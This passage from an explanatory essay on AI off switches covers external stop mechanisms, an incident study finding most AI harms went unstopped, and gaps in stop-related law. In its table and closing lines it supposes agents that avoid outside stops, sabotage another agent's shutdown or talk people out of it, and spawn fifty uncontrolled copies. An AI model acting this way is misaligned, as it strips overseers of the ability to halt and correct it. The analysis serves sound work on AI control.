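Common engineering advice is to put the off switch outside the agent's reasoning loop. The program that runs the model checks for a stop signal before carrying out each action, so the model doesn't decide whether to comply. *The Law of Stop* likewise recommends layers of external control that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Operators can withdraw some of an agent's tools or permissions, revoke its identity and all its authorisations, or enforce a stop in hardware.

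An outside switch makes a stop more reliable, but the 2016 proofs may apply less well to it because they cover only overrides built into the agent. To the agent, an outside stop is more like a power cut, which it may foresee or learn to avoid. Designers who want both reliable stops and the proofs' guarantees would have to record each outside stop as an override of the agent's action, or correct for it in some other way.

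Some systems are also dangerous to stop abruptly. *The Law of Stop* compares them to a chemical plant, where a sudden halt can cause the leak the operators wanted to prevent, and to a railway, where stopping one train affects all the others. An agent halfway through a bank transfer or a change to a power grid may likewise need to stop in a particular order.

### Who may press it

A working switch does nothing if nobody uses it. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and later died. The hazard was visible and anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, which worked, but people walked past for more than twenty minutes without doing so.

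For *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez had two language models from different companies independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. When deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores caused the harm, people often had a practical way to intervene but no clear legal authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, people mostly lacked the technical means to intervene.

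The 80 per cent is not a failure rate for off switches, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out cases in which someone stopped a system before it did harm. Most of these systems also probably had no tendency to resist being stopped.

The law offers little guidance so far. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or a similar procedure, but it doesn't specify who may order a suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may start again.

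Members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. By early October, Congress had not enacted it or any other federal law for stopping AI systems. State laws on AI mostly required companies to report, assess or disclose risks. California's legislature had passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

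### Motives, engineering and authority

Two questions help separate these difficulties. Would each one remain if no agent cared whether people interrupted or stopped any agent, including itself? Would it remain if a single button worked on every copy in every situation and no agent could tamper with it?

| Difficulty | Remains if no agent cares about being stopped? | Remains with a perfect button? |
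|---|---|---|
| Bob's car tailgates so that Adam won't brake | No | Yes |
| Agents sabotage another agent's shutdown | No | No, though they could still talk people out of pressing it |
| False observations trap an agent where people can't interrupt it | Yes | No |
| A stop command misses some copies | Yes | No |
| Nobody knows who runs the agents | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody has authority to stop them, or nobody acts | Yes | Yes |

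Only the first two rows concern what the agents want or have learned to prefer, which is the subject of the 2016 proofs. The problems in the other rows would remain even if every agent were completely willing to stop.

An agent's motives can also create engineering problems. An agent that wants to finish a large job quickly may start fifty copies of itself without considering its off switch, and people would then have to find and stop each copy.
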